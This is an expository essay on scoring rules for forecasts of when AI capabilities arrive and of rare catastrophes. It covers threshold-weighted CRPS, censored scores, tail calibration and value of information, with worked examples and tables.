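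## How should a forecast of when a capability arrives be scored?

Many questions about AI risk are about when something will happen. A company that needs two years to build a safeguard wants to know how likely it is that a dangerous capability arrives within two years, and it can't get that probability from a single best-guess date. A full timeline forecast gives, for every date z, the probability F(z) that the capability will have arrived by then. F(z) never falls as z gets later, and it can level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the capability may never arrive.

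### A Brier score for every date

CRPS treats each date as a separate yes-or-no question, "Will it have arrived by then?", and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here y is the arrival date, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the capability has arrived by date z and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster is certain of a single date, CRPS is the distance between that date and the real one. With time in years, a forecast of July 2028 for a capability that arrives in July 2030 scores 2.

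The log score also works for dates. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual date, so probability placed on nearby dates earns no credit. Suppose a capability arrives in January 2030. One forecaster gave a 90% chance to 2029 and 2% to 2030, another gave 90% to 2027 and 5% to 2030, and both put the rest after 2030. If the grader counts whole years, the second forecaster gets the better log score, because 5% is more than 2%. The first does better under CRPS, which adds up Brier scores across dates. The first forecaster's Brier scores at the four year-ends from 2027 to 2030 total 0.82, compared with 2.43 for the second, and lower is better. CRPS is probably the better choice for AI capabilities, since delays in testing and announcing them can easily move the recorded date by a few months.

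### Giving some dates more weight

James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced CRPS in 1976 and noted that a grader could count some cut-offs more than others. Gneiting and Ranjan later named the result the threshold-weighted CRPS:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

"Threshold" here means a cut-off date, not the probability at which someone should act. The grader assigns each cut-off z a weight w(z) before anyone forecasts. The arrival date determines how each yes-or-no question resolves, but not how much it counts. The score is therefore a sum of Brier scores with fixed weights, and an honest forecast minimizes the expected value of every term. If every cut-off has a positive weight, the score is strictly proper.

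Suppose Ann and Ben forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive:

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

If the capability arrives in 2028, the first question resolves no and the other three resolve yes. Ann's Brier scores are 0.04, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.81. The next table gives the totals for an early and a late arrival, first with equal weights and then with the first two year-ends counting five times as much as the others.

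| Arrival and weights | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, equal weights | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2028, first two dates count five times | 2.41 | 3.31 |
| 2030, equal weights | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2030, first two dates count five times | 1.41 | 0.71 |

With equal weights, Ben wins narrowly whether the capability arrives in 2028 or 2030. With the heavier early weights, Ann wins by a wide margin if it arrives in 2028 and loses by a wide margin if it arrives in 2030. Heavier early weights raise the penalty for a false early alarm as well as for a missed early arrival, so they don't favor people with short timelines.

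The result is very different if the weight depends on when the capability actually arrives. Suppose the grader multiplies a forecaster's whole score by five if the capability arrives before the end of 2028. Someone who believes Ben's numbers then gets the best expected score by reporting about 14%, 56%, 83% and 94%, which nearly triples the stated chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

Weighting the cut-offs is the same as stretching the calendar and then using the ordinary CRPS, as scoringrules explains. In the example above, 2027 and 2028 each count as five years. The grader can therefore choose weights by asking how many months of error about a late date would do as much harm as one month of error about an early one.

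Weighting dates doesn't fix the Brier score's weakness with small probabilities, because a tiny regret multiplied by five is still tiny. A grader who cares about errors in small probabilities can use another proper score at each cut-off, and researchers have built a version of CRPS that adds up log scores.

### Log scores for part of the timeline

Some graders want a log score that emphasizes early dates. In 2007 the economists Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome y, giving w(y) × ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. If the weight is 1 for dates up to some limit r and 0 afterwards, forecasters can score well by putting all their probability before r.

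Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, show that a weighted log score can rank a wrong forecast above the true one. They drew 10,000 sets of 2,000 numbers from a bell curve and compared two forecasts, the true curve and one with fatter tails. Only numbers below −2.5, about 12 in each set, counted toward the score. The fat-tailed forecast gave a higher density to all of those numbers, so the weighted log score ranked it first almost every time.

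They proposed two replacements. For a region of interest that ends at r, and with higher scores being better, these are:

- The conditional likelihood score is ln(f(y)/F(r)) if the event happens by r, and 0 otherwise.
- The censored likelihood score is ln f(y) if the event happens by r, and ln(1 − F(r)) otherwise.

Suppose the grader cares only about arrivals up to the end of 2028 and counts whole years. Ann gave 20% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, while Ben gave 5% and 15%. Cara gave 50% to each year, which rules out any later arrival.

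| Score | Ann, arrives 2028 | Ben, arrives 2028 | Cara, arrives 2028 | Ann, later | Ben, later | Cara, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted log | −1.61 | −1.90 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional likelihood | −0.69 | −0.29 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Censored likelihood | −1.61 | −1.90 | −0.69 | −0.51 | −0.22 | minus infinity |

Under the weighted log score, Cara never does worse than Ann. The conditional score removes her advantage but gives them both the same score, because both think 2027 and 2028 equally likely if the capability arrives by the end of 2028. The censored score penalizes Cara if the capability arrives later. In the simulation by Diks and colleagues, both replacements favored the true curve, and the censored score was better at detecting the wrong one.

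Metaculus does something similar on questions about dates. If the event happens within the question's range, the site scores the forecast by the logarithm of the density at the actual date. If the event falls outside the range, the site scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end of the range, as it would on a yes-or-no question.

*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind the censored score to other scoring rules. The method leaves a forecast unchanged inside the region of interest, merges all outcomes outside it into one, and then applies a strictly proper score. De Punder and colleagues prove that an honest forecast of the region is then strictly best. Two forecasts that agree inside the region get the same score, whatever they predict elsewhere.

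They illustrate the need for this with a vase that holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected log score over all three colours is 0.20 higher than Jim's. But Jim is right about his chance of winning the car, and once the grader merges orange and blue, his expected score is 0.07 higher than hers.

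This method turns CRPS into the threshold-weighted CRPS when the region is everything before a date or everything after it. For a window in the middle, such as 2029 to 2030, the two scores can differ. The threshold-weighted CRPS still depends on whether a forecaster puts the remaining probability before 2029 or after 2030, while merging removes that distinction. De Punder and colleagues offer an alternative for graders who want to ignore the distinction, but accept that the threshold-weighted CRPS can have merits. For a dangerous capability, the grader should usually keep the distinction, because arrival before the window means the danger is already here.

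Unlike the conditional score, the censored log score provably gives the most powerful possible test between two fully specified forecasts of a region when the grader makes no assumptions about what happens outside it. This result strengthens the case for weighted scores, but it doesn't cover the common situation in which both forecasts are wrong.

### Questions that are still open

Graders rarely want to wait until every capability has arrived, so they may score only the forecasts for those that have. This favors short timelines, just as scoring only the disasters that occurred favors forecasts of disaster (the forecaster's dilemma). Suppose 100 capabilities each have a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance of arriving in 2028. At the end of 2028, about 20 have arrived, 5 of them in 2027. If the grader scores only those 20, the forecast that scores best gives every capability a 25%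 chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 100% chance by the end of 2028, although the actual chances were 5% and 20%.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) tested the shortcut on 10,000 simulated products that failed after six months on average. Three of their forecasters knew when each product entered the last stage of its life, which lasted one month on average. Of these three, one knew that average, one thought it was half a month, and one thought it was three months.

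| Forecaster | CRPS, all products after they have failed | CRPS, only failures in the first 4 months | CRPS up to month 6, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 |
| Expects failure too early | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 |
| Expects failure too late | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 |

Only 21% of the products failed in the first four months, and the forecaster who expected failure too early scored best on those. In the last column, the grader corrects for this by including every product, failed or not, and adding up the Brier scores only for cut-offs before a fixed grading date. This is the threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 before the grading date and 0 afterwards. The grader already knows whether the event had happened by each of those cut-offs, so questions that are still open can be scored too.

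The survival-CRPS, a score from medical statistics, stops at the grading date for open questions but uses the full CRPS for resolved ones. Forecasters can exploit this by putting all their remaining probability just after the grading date, which improves their score if the event happens before that date and doesn't change it if the question is still open. When Taggart and colleagues applied this score at two months, the forecaster who expected failure too early won again.

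Scoring forecasts only up to a fixed date works even when most questions are still open on that date. Taggart and colleagues compared two Australian systems that forecast when rivers will flood within the next seven days. In more than 81% of cases, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level in that time. The better system still had a clearly lower average score for minor floods, 3.3 hours against 3.7. The method also works for events that may never happen, because it needs only the probabilities up to the grading date. The grader has to choose that date in advance, because ending the scoring period just after a striking capability arrives would make the weight depend on the outcome again.

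Many forecasters give one date instead of a full timeline, and how to score it depends on whether it is a median or an average. To score a median, a grader can move the forecast and the actual date back to the grading date if they fall after it, then measure the distance between them. In a review at the end of 2028, medians of 2030 and 2045 therefore get the same score. Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method works for an average date. The average depends on how far into the future the late possibilities stretch, which the grader hasn't observed, and it isn't finite if the forecaster thinks the capability may never arrive. Organizers should therefore ask for medians or, better, for probabilities by several dates.

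Keeping only resolved questions can also give away the answers. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve in 2024 only if the answer is yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset for testing AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another, had answers that a forecaster could infer from the fact that they had resolved. The paper recommends using only questions for which the grader could by now have confirmed every possible answer. That rules out "Will AI be able to do this before 2040?", but a grader with a full timeline forecast can still score the probability it gave to the capability arriving by today.

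### When the evidence stops at different times

Sometimes graders lose track of a question before the planned date, for example because a company stops publishing its test results. Suppose there are 200 capabilities, again with a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance of arriving in 2028. At the end of 2027, 10 have arrived, and the graders lose track of a random half of the other 190. By the end of 2028, they have seen 15 more arrive and 80 not arrive. Of the 105 capabilities with known outcomes, 25 have arrived, so a forecaster who gave each a 24% chance of arriving by then would beat one who gave the correct 20%.

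The standard remedy weights each case in inverse proportion to its chance of remaining under observation. The 95 capabilities that the graders followed into 2028 count double, which gives 40 arrivals out of 200, or 20%. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that the reweighted Brier score has the same expected value as the ordinary one would have with complete records, even though the weights depend partly on the outcome. For example, an arrival in 2027 counts half as much as one in 2028.

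Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend this to CRPS and several other scores. They average the score over all the times at which observation might have ended, given what the grader saw. Their version of CRPS is

∫ F(z)² dz up to the arrival date y, plus ∫ (G(z)/G(y)) × (1 − F(z))² dz after it,

where G(z) is the chance that observation lasts beyond date z. If observation ends before the capability arrives, the grader uses only the first part and stops at the last date observed.

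The grader must take the drop-out rates from the observation records or a separate model of them, not from the forecast being scored. In simulations, some earlier methods that recalculated the weights from each forecast ranked the true forecast below all four false ones. The rates may differ between kinds of question. If companies withhold more biology results than coding results, the grader needs a separate rate for each, because *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* warns that the reweighted scores are generally improper when such differences are not accounted for.

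Even with the right rates, the method assumes that drop-out gives no further information about when the capability will arrive. That is doubtful for AI, since a company might stop publishing because its models are getting close to a dangerous level. Jonkers and colleagues point out that a grader generally can't work out the size of the resulting error from the records alone. Requiring companies to report results until a fixed date would help the grader more than any formula.

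No proper score can grade the part of a timeline that hasn't happened yet. At the end of 2028, a forecaster who expects a capability in 2029 and one who thinks it will never arrive get the same score if they gave the same probabilities for arrival dates through 2028. A good record over two years is therefore only indirect evidence about someone's forecast for 2040.

### When a question resolves early

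A question such as "Will this capability arrive before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the grader averages daily scores only until the question resolves, as in the ACE tournament, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the probability of yes. Metaculus removes this incentive by counting each remaining day as a zero in the average.

Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who is forecasting whether he will be fired this year. He has a performance review this week and sees a 20% chance of failing it and being fired on the spot. If he passes, he still has a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. His honest forecast is 24% this week (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) and 5% for the other 51 weeks. He could instead forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

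Metaculus scores him with its Baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The table shows his expected score if the site averages only over the weeks before resolution, and his expected score if it counts the remaining weeks as zeros.

| Strategy | Average until resolution | Zeros for the remaining weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 24%, then 5% | +36 | +56 |
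| Exaggerated: 99%, then 5% | +68 | +48 |

Without the zeros, exaggerating nearly doubles Alex's expected score, because the first week makes up his whole score if he is fired that week but only a fifty-second of it if he isn't. His best forecast for the first week would be about 93%. With the zeros, the first week always counts for a fifty-second, so he does best by forecasting honestly. Metaculus says that giving extra weight afterwards to the days before resolution "is not proper".

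The zeros make early arrivals count for very little, which is a drawback for AI risk. Suppose a question runs for four years and the capability arrives after three months. If only those three months counted, a forecaster who said 60% throughout would be 491 points ahead of one who said 2%. Averaging in zeros for the remaining time cuts the lead to 31 points, although the first forecaster gave a far better warning of what may be the most important event in the tournament.

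An organizer can reduce this problem, while still giving forecasters an incentive to be honest, by announcing in advance that early days will count for more. If each day in the first three months has ten times the weight of a later day, the same forecaster leads by 196 points. An organizer could instead use what Metaculus calls a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one specified time. If that time is soon after the question opens, a capability that arrives three months later counts as fully as one that arrives in the last week. However, forecasters then have no reason to update their forecasts after that time.

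## How much can a track record show about rare catastrophes?

Even a score that rewards honesty can be weak evidence of how well someone forecasts catastrophes, because their record may not contain any. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and another gives one in a million. An official who doesn't know whom to trust might compare their scores on other questions.

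The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that this wouldn't help. The first forecaster could have the better record because of slightly better forecasts on everyday questions and still overestimate rare risks by a factor of thousands. They call such overestimates "empirically undetectable".

### A hundred million questions or a thousand?

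Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that each forecaster must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

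A footnote gives the calculation, in which ε is G's floor, here 0.01. G is wrong on only a fraction ε of events, and F's expected advantage on those is roughly ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² under the log score and ε³ under the Brier score. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

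The footnote also assumes that F and G answer different questions. F can then lose through bad luck on ordinary events, such as a few that it gave a 60% chance but that didn't happen. Nearly all of this noise comes from the 99% of questions on which G is just as accurate as F. If both answer the same questions, as in most tournaments, their scores on that 99% are identical, so luck on those questions doesn't affect which of them wins.

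The recalculation that follows is the present author's own. On a shared question with a true probability below ε, F's advantage has an average of about ε/4 and a variance of about ε/4 under the log score. Under the Brier score, the average is about ε²/3 and the variance about ε³/3. If the total advantage roughly follows a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of winning when

number of questions = 2.7 × variance / (average advantage)².

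This gives about 10.8/ε questions for the log score and 8.1/ε for the Brier score, counting only questions below the floor.

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, order of magnitude in the essay | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for each forecaster, calculated in full | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Shared, with true probabilities from 0% to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
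| Shared, with true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The bell curve is a rough approximation here, because only about five events will happen among 1,080 such questions. Allowing for this raises the numbers in the last row to about 1,400 and 1,000.

The lower Brier figures don't mean that the Brier score is better for identifying the more accurate forecaster. If each of these events really had a 1% chance, as G forecast, F would still score better about one time in five after 810 questions under the Brier score, but only about one time in nine after 1,080 questions under the log score.

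So a grader could detect G's overestimates with about a thousand shared tail questions. That is a lot, but a large forecasting platform could collect that many on subjects such as extreme weather or company failures.

### Too few comparable catastrophes

The argument is much stronger for AI catastrophes. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Detecting a floor of 0.01% therefore takes more than 100,000 tail questions, and detecting a floor of one in a million takes more than ten million. The grader needs enough questions for about five of the rare events to happen, however low the floor is.

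Larger probabilities would be easier to test if comparable questions existed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38%. If there were 100 comparable and independent questions, the chance that none of the events happened would be 5% if the true probability of each was 3%, and 68% if it was 0.38%. But there is only one such question, it runs until 2100, and if humans did go extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts.

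Replacing a question about one rare catastrophe with many smaller questions about AI disasters doesn't solve the problem, because the answers may all depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of 300 possible disasters has an independent 10% chance of happening, and if it isn't, none of them can happen. The correct forecast for each disaster is 1%, yet there is a 90% chance that none happens. If each disaster instead had an independent 1% chance, the chance that none happens would be only 5%.

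Narayanan and Kapoor describe two further barriers. One is the lack of a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections has little to do with aliens. They think past forecasts are equally weak evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction. The other barrier is the long wait for answers. Graders can shorten the wait by rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts, but this doesn't provide a reference class or additional rare events.

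Defenders of probability estimates reply that numbers are useful even when nobody can check them. Words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and people interpret them very differently. Numbers also show when opinion is changing. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on each.

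Forecasters can also say which earlier events would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, considers a major AI-assisted cyberattack 1% likely, and would raise the risk to 2% if the attack happened. Another puts the risk at 10%, considers the attack 80% likely, and would raise the risk only to 10.2%. If the attack happens, their Brier scores on that question are 0.98 and 0.04, which is a good reason to trust the second person more about cyberattacks. But the scores don't show whether 2% or 10.2% is the better estimate of the risk of catastrophe after the attack.

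This reply is a good reason to state probabilities, but not to treat a particular one as accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting AI milestones, where past success is evidence of skill.

### A quiet record favors the lowest forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate the risk of rare events. They think the log score penalizes underestimates so heavily when a rare event happens that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk can expect a better score by reporting the higher end of their range.

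Under a proper score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of that range, as they acknowledge in another footnote. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. The average is 1.7%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. Reporting 1.7% wouldn't be an exaggeration, because it is this forecaster's overall probability that the event will happen.

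The harsh penalty for underestimates also applies only if the event happens, which it usually doesn't in a short record. The table shows the chance that none of a set of independent events happens.

| Number of questions | If each event has a 1% chance | If each event has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | almost 0% | 5% |

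When none of the forecast events happens, the lowest forecast scores best under every strictly proper scoring rule. If 50 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none happens, and someone who reported 0.1% for each then beats someone who correctly reported 1%. Small tournaments are therefore likely to reward underestimates of rare risks, at least until one of the events happens.

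Each question that resolves without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose an official initially thinks that the yearly risk of some catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. After 69 years without a catastrophe, the lower figure would be twice as plausible as the higher one. A catastrophe in the first year would make the higher figure 10,000 times as plausible as the lower one.

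### Does focusing on extremes provide more evidence?

Weighted scores for amounts and dates can emphasize the extreme outcomes that matter most, but Lerch and colleagues found that these scores were not consistently quicker than unweighted scores to show who forecasts extremes better.

They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. Suppose one of two forecasts is exactly right, and a grader accepts a fixed risk of wrongly rejecting one of them. The most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to all the data. This is the same as comparing their total log scores, so a test that ignores part of the data can't do better.

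The lemma helps explain why the plain log score often beat the weighted scores when Lerch and colleagues compared a true bell curve with a fatter-tailed forecast, especially when the cut-off was extreme. They chose the sample size so that about five observations would fall beyond the cut-off. With a cut-off 2.5 standard deviations below the average, that takes about 800 observations, and the plain log score uses all of them.

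The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues designed another test that was more favorable to weighted scores. They drew 100 observations and compared two imperfect forecasts that differed only for values above zero. One forecast was an equal blend of the true distribution and the other forecast, so it was better under any proper score.

As the cut-off rose, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favored the better forecast more often if the true distribution had thin tails. If it had fat tails, they favored the better forecast less often and the worse one more often. When none of the 100 observations passes the cut-off, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put beyond it, and the forecast that put less there scores better. The scores may therefore have done well with thin tails because the better forecast was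 also the one that put less probability beyond the cut-off.

They also compared models of US economic growth and inflation over 106 quarters, about a tenth of which counted as extreme. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the models similarly to the ordinary CRPS, but the differences between models were generally less statistically significant under the weighted score.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* objects that these simulations couldn't show the main benefit of weighting, which is to ignore a forecaster's mistakes outside the region that matters. In the test with 100 observations, both forecasts were correct below zero, so ignoring that region couldn't help. Even so, weighting can't make up for a lack of extreme events.

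### Why expected scores can't identify the right tail

Some properties of a forecast are hard to test even with a huge dataset. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that a forecast can have a completely wrong tail and still get almost the best possible expected score. This is true of every proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions.

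The result is about forecasts of amounts, such as the damage from an AI incident. Here, the "tail" is how the chance of exceeding an amount behaves as the amount approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if there is no maximum. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if the ratio of its chance to the other's grows without limit as the amount increases this way.

The proof uses the true distribution, T, and a distribution with a heavier tail, H. A forecaster reports a blend, M, that gives H a small weight λ and T the rest. However small λ is, the most extreme amounts in M come almost entirely from H, so M has the wrong tail.

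M's expected score must still be close to T's. If M were the true distribution, a proper score would have to give M the best expected score. But M is nearly the same as T, so if M did much worse than T on outcomes drawn from T, it would also do worse than T on outcomes drawn from M. Where lower scores are better, the exact limit is

M's regret when T is true ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (T's regret when H is true).

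The right-hand side falls to zero as λ does.

For example, suppose the chance that an incident causes more than x billion dollars of damage is e^(−x). A forecaster puts 99.9% weight on this distribution and 0.1% on a heavier-tailed one in which the chance is 1/(1 + x)². The true chance of more than $20 billion in damage is one in 485 million, but the forecaster puts it at one in 440,000, about 1,100 times too high. The perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.5, and this forecast's is worse by only 0.000000026.

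Asking experts directly about the tail doesn't help. Suppose a grader asks only for the largest possible loss, which is $10 billion under an expert's distribution. If the score rewards honest answers, "$10 billion" must have a better expected score than "$1 trillion". If the expert then adds a tiny chance of losses up to $1 trillion, the expected scores barely change, so "$10 billion" still has the better one, although the right answer is now $1 trillion. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no score can reward honest answers to such questions. Under mild conditions, a grader also can't solve the problem by asking for any finite number of other properties of the distribution and calculating the answer from them.

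Using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if at least one proper score in a collection always penalizes too heavy a tail by some minimum amount, the collection's largest penalty for too light a tail is unlimited. Such a collection could distinguish correct forecasts from incorrect ones, but it would be useless for ranking imperfect forecasters. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) proposes another way to rank heavy-tailed forecasts, by rescaling the largest observations and applying proper scores to them. This still requires enough large observations.

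It is still possible to score a single yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI incident will cause more than $20 billion of damage by 2030 or whether a capability will arrive by a given date. The forecast is one probability, and blending in a little of another forecast changes it only a little. Under a strictly proper score, any particular error in that probability has a definite positive regret, though it may be tiny. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that users often need something less extreme than the tail itself, such as the loss that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, and a score can reward honest forecasts of that.

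### Checking the tail directly

Instead of relying on a score, a grader can check whether forecasts of extreme outcomes match what happens. Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if it passes two tests as the cut-off becomes more and more extreme:

- **Occurrence:** outcomes pass the cut-off as often as forecast. The grader divides the number that passed it by the sum of the forecast probabilities, and the result should be close to 1.
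- **Severity:** outcomes that pass the cut-off exceed it by as much as forecast. For each one, the grader calculates the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller excess, assuming the cut-off was passed. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Both tests are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how severe extreme outcomes are once they happen, yet assign every one of them ten times too high a probability. A forecaster can also be right about how often they happen but badly underestimate their severity.

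Allen and colleagues tested this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's forecasts using two distributions, one with a thinner tail than the other. The thinner-tailed version had a CRPS about 1% better, so a forecaster who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen it, but it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The other version was much more reliable, though it failed the severity test at 5 and 10 millimetres. It passed at 15, where the occurrence test was borderline.

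Developers of statistical models can't rely on a proper score to ensure good calibration in the tails, where extreme events lie. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a model with the wrong form may improve its score by becoming more informative but less well calibrated. The paper proposes adding a penalty for poor tail calibration during training.

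A forecaster can have good tail calibration without much skill. Someone who always reports the long-run distribution of rainfall passes both tests, but can't say which days will be dangerous. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the tests within groups of similar cases. A grader of AI forecasts could check biological and cyber risks separately, since overestimates of one might hide underestimates of the other.

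The method also needs many extreme events. About 400 of the rainfall measurements exceeded 15 millimetres, but there may be no AI catastrophes to score. A grader can still use the occurrence test on yes-or-no questions by comparing the sum of the stated probabilities with the number of events. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5% to each of 400 independent tail questions, and so expects two events. If six or more happen, the forecasts were probably too low, because accurate forecasts would lead to this less than 2% of the time. If none happen, that is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, because accurate ones would lead to this 13% of the time. With 40 questions, accurate forecasts of 5% each would also have a 13% chance of being followed by no events, so a record with no events couldn't reliably show that a forecaster's probabilities were ten times too high.

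## Who decides which questions matter most, and how?

Someone has to choose the weights, and a good starting point is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning a question's answer instead of before. This is better than giving the most weight to the worst events, because the answer to a question about a terrible event may not help with any decision.

### What an answer is worth

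The AI company in the earlier example should spend $2 million on delaying a release if its model has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous and causing a $100 million loss. If the company now puts that chance at 3%, releasing has an expected loss of $3 million, so it will delay.

Before the release date, outside testers will try to get working weapon instructions out of the model. The company thinks the testers have a 10% chance of succeeding. Success would raise the probability of danger to 21%, and failure would lower it to 1%. If the company waits for the result, it will delay after a success, at a cost of $2 million, and release after a failure, with an expected loss of $1 million. Its expected cost falls from $2 million to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = $1.1 million, so the value of information is $0.9 million.

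A graver question is whether an AI-assisted attack somewhere else will kill more than a thousand people before the release date. The company thinks the chance is 1%. It would raise its probability that its own model is dangerous to 50% if an attack happened, and lower it to about 2.5% if none did. Both are above 2%, so the company will delay either way, and the answer has no value to it. A government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines might find the same answer extremely valuable.

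A forecast of the test result can't be worth more than the result itself, unless it contains other useful information. The company should therefore pay at most $0.9 million for the forecast.

These figures assume the company cares only about expected money. For people who dislike risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives two other measures: the expected gain in utility and the most someone should pay for the answer.

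### Asking which answers would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, because it is hard to list every decision that depends on that risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters.

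In interviews of about an hour, participants first gave their probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. Interviewers then usually asked for an event that might happen by about 2030, was at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability a lot. They repeated this for later dates, assuming the earlier events had happened. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is called a conditional tree. A team of writers turned the participants' ideas into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Participants could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

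Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction if the answer was yes. The researchers used these to calculate

informativeness = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no).

D is the log regret from the first section, here for keeping the old extinction probability instead of updating it on the answer. The total is the expected improvement in the log score on the extinction question. McCaslin and colleagues divided it by the improvement from learning for certain whether extinction will happen, so 100% means that the answer would remove all uncertainty about extinction and 0% means that it would not change the probability.

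One question was whether AI systems would block many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030. One superforecaster gave this only a 0.5% chance, but said that if it happened, the risk of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The question's informativeness for that person was 25%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

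The comparison somewhat favors the interviews, because most of the 13 questions had already passed a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. The averages also depend heavily on individuals. The question about blocked voting and travel had the highest average of the 2030 questions, 3.55%, but without the superforecaster described above it would have been about 0.5%.

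Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 17%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The two groups disagreed about which questions were informative, too:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI blocks many people from voting, travel or money by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| A panel says by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
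| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No AI that is both generally capable and apparently aligned exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

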